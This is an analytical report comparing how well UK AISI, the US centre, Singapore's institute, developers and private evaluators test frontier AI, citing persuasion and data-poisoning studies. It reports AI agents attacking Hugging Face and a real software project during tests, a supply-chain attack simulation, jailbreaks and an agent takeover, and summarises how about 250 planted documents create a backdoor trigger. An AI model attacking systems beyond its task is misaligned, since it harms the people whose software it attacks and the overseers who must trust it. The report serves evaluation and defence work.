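UK AISI shares credit for the study with universities. Five of the ten authors worked at the institute, some of them also at Oxford, and the other five came from Oxford, MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that Nature published a related study at the same time and David Rand was a senior author of both.

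#### AI against skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
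|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did not become significantly more persuasive.

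The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years added about 7 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, which most of them don't usually do in their work, so the result doesn't show that AI would raise more than they would on a doorstep.

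Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation seems to have little lasting influence, though many conversations might have more. The paper is a preprint, so it adds less than the Science study on the third criterion.

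Persuasion research is a good subject for a public body. A developer could afford to run the experiments, but people might reasonably doubt a company's study of whether its own product can manipulate them.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting documents in a model's training data to change how it behaves. An attacker might use it to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

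*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The paper came from a joint project of UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

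A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest training set had 260 billion:

- 250 documents × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the training data.
- 0.1% of the training data = 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents.

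An attacker might therefore need to plant a few hundred web pages instead of more than a hundred thousand.

The study does not show that anyone could sabotage a finished product this way. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they triggered as low-stakes. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add later. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

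The division of work is useful evidence about what an institute can do. Xander Davies and Robert Kirk of UK AISI led the project, and Alexandra Souly, also of UK AISI, ran most of the smaller experiments. The researchers did some of this work on British public supercomputers. But UK AISI relied on Anthropic's researchers to design and run the 72 full training runs, which were the most expensive part of the research and provided the main result.

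*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls the result a critical finding. This citation is evidence of influence on other researchers, but citing a result is much easier than adopting a method.

### UK AISI on adoption, breadth and speed

The best evidence that others adopt UK AISI's methods is still that METR and Apollo Research use Inspect, the institute's testing software. Beaumont says that governments, companies and academics also use Inspect's companion tools, including ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping AI agents under control. That claim is the institute's own account and includes no figures.

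However, a tester can use Inspect without running any of UK AISI's tests. There is little evidence that others have adopted the tests themselves. CAISI used The Last Ones to assess Kimi K3, but in a joint project with UK AISI. UK AISI also keeps some of its tests private so that developers cannot train models on them, which makes wide adoption harder. A low score on this criterion may therefore partly reflect good practice.

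UK AISI seems to test more widely than it publishes. The titles and summaries on its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 mention models from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers, but none from Google, although the AI minister has said that the institute tests Google's models before release. The persuasion studies do report results for models from Google and xAI, but they don't cover cyber attacks or weapons.

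How quickly the institute publishes depends on the kind of work. It published its results on Claude Mythos Preview about a week after Anthropic announced the model. The experiments in the Science study ended in May 2025, the preprint appeared in July and the journal published the paper in December. By then developers had released newer models. The third and fifth criteria therefore conflict, and an institute that wants to meet both has to publish quick results and slower, more careful research.

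### The American centre and Singapore's institute

The US centre also meets the first criterion, because it found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI then had to fix. It probably matches UK AISI on breadth, since it has agreements with five American developers and has tested several Chinese models.

Its record on methods is harder to judge. In the DualChem chemistry test, Scale AI expected models to refuse most often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but FedScoop reports that they showed no such pattern. This finding is useful to people who design safeguards. Because Scale built the test, however, DualChem is better evidence of the centre's ability to choose a good partner and a worthwhile problem than of its leadership in test design.

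NIST is also building a wider testing service, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the service would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This could eventually help the US do better on the second and fourth criteria.

The centre does worst on the fifth criterion, judging by public evidence. Because of the halt on publishing assessments, outsiders can't tell whether its testing kept pace with new models.

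Singapore's institute has a much smaller public record. It helped lead the International Network's joint exercise on testing agents in 2025, and it has published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions. This work is evidence that it contributes to methods, but it does not establish whether the institute has found faults that developers missed or can test unreleased models from several companies. An institute that concentrates on shared methods has fewer chances to find such faults, so its smaller record does not mean that its staff are less skilled.

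### What only developers can do

The poisoning study also gives a sense of how far outside research is from the frontier. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a model at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 13 billion parameters × 260 billion tokens ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

Hackenburg and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Each of the largest models in the poisoning study therefore took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. The number of poisoned documents needed might stay the same at today's much larger scale, but only a developer could check this directly.

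Developers can also run several versions of the same training process to find out what caused a behaviour. UK AISI could not do this when it tried to explain why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

A developer's staff can also inspect a model's internals whenever they like. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which red-teaming was more effective when testers had access to a model's internal state than when they could only send requests and read replies.

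These advantages don't make developers better at every kind of test, because a skilled outsider with far fewer resources can still think of an attack they overlook. For example, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's huge automated search for them.

A research partnership can give an institute some of what it lacks. Beaumont describes UK AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind, which covers shared access to data and joint publications on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. The company still decides what to share, so the arrangement works best on questions that the company also wants to answer.

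### Private evaluators

METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Unlike a pre-deployment test, this kind of work involves reconstructing what the agents did and why, which requires the developer's own records.

METR has become an obvious choice for such investigations. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine its incidents too, and UK AISI wanted METR to review the accident in its own cyber tests. When a government institute asks a private group to judge its work, that is good evidence of the group's standing. METR has a stronger claim than UK AISI to lead in investigating other organisations, because UK AISI's most detailed incident investigation is of its own accident.

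In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They could follow a model through training and raise concerns long before release. If the companies keep their promise, private evaluators could get closer to a developer's work than UK AISI does when it receives a nearly finished model.

A pledge is only weak evidence of access. The arrangement will be much more useful if someone other than the company chooses the evaluators, and if the evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes without losing their places. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff may also find it harder to criticise them. A government institute could supply some of the evaluators, or test the finished model separately to check for anything the embedded team missed.

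Public and private testing already overlap. According to Beaumont, an exercise that UK AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. SpecterOps and Irregular also contributed to UK AISI's cyber work. Some of the institute's reputation therefore depends on the expertise of private companies that other clients could also hire.

### The comparison by field

| Field | Who seems to lead | Main evidence | Confidence |
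|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | UK AISI, among those who publish | It builds its own ranges and compares rival models on them | Moderate, because developers may have better tests that they keep private |
| Biology and chemistry | No clear leader | UK AISI publishes little in detail, and Scale built the US centre's chemistry test | Low |
| Safeguards | UK AISI at finding weaknesses, developers at building defences | By December 2025 UK AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested | High that UK AISI is very good, moderate that it is better than private teams |
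| Persuasion | UK AISI and its university partners | Two very large studies, one of them in Science | Fairly high |
| Alignment | Developers | They control training and can inspect a model fully | Moderate |

UK AISI's strongest fields differ in how much they depend on developers. Persuasion research needs almost no special access, because researchers can use commercially available models. In safeguards research, developers give the institute a great deal of help, including details of how their filters work. The institute is weaker in alignment, where the most informative experiments often require control over how a developer trains its model.

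Biology and chemistry are the hardest fields to judge. Governments may well be ahead because of their secret knowledge of weapons, which proved useful for Anthropic's nuclear filter. But the most important results are not public, so the public record cannot show who is ahead.

The alignment row could also change. UK AISI's Alignment Project announced in February 2026 that it was funding 60 research projects and had raised £27 million with its partners. Irving argues in *Reflections on AISI* that no single approach to alignment is particularly likely to work. If he is right, funding many outside groups to try different ideas may add more than having one institute try to match what developers already do.

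### Whether other countries could copy the UK

Some of UK AISI's best work is fairly cheap. If the 77,000 people in the persuasion experiments each took 15 minutes and earned £12 an hour, the rate the later study paid its ordinary persuaders, their pay would come to 77,000 × 0.25 × £12 = £231,000. Staff, computing and recruitment fees would add to this, but many governments could afford such a study. They could also test open-weight models with Inspect, which is free.

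Full pre-deployment testing is much harder to copy. UK AISI's budget of at least £60 million a year pays for separate teams in cyber security, biology, safeguards and alignment. A smaller institute could probably afford one good team, and would do better to choose a field where it has local expertise than to cover every field thinly. It could then trade results with other institutes. The UK's agreements with Australia and Germany could support this kind of exchange.

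The UK's results owe something to timing as well as money. The institute started when few other governments were recruiting senior AI researchers, and it attracted some from OpenAI and DeepMind. The Bletchley Park summit also gave the Prime Minister an unusual chance to ask nine companies for access at once. A new institute would have to compete for the same small group of experts and ask developers to support another round of tests before each release.

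The departures of 2026 are an early test of how much UK AISI depended on particular people. Irving and Beaumont had both left by the end of August, and in the next two months the institute published its simulation of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks, its analysis of Mythos 5 and two studies of biological AI tools. This is somewhat encouraging, but staff probably began much of the work under the previous leaders, and two months is too short to tell whether the institute can keep attracting people of the same quality.

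The American centre had talented staff, agreements with the main developers and the backing of a much richer country, but its small budget and the limits on publishing left it with a thinner public record than UK AISI's. Another government that wanted results like UK AISI's would have to give its institute money and freedom to publish, as well as skilled staff and access to developers.

Most other institutes focus on guidance, research or monitoring and have not tried to copy the UK's whole programme. Their shorter records are therefore weak evidence that copying it would fail. A second country that paid for a full technical team, secured early access to models and let the team publish for several years would provide much better evidence.
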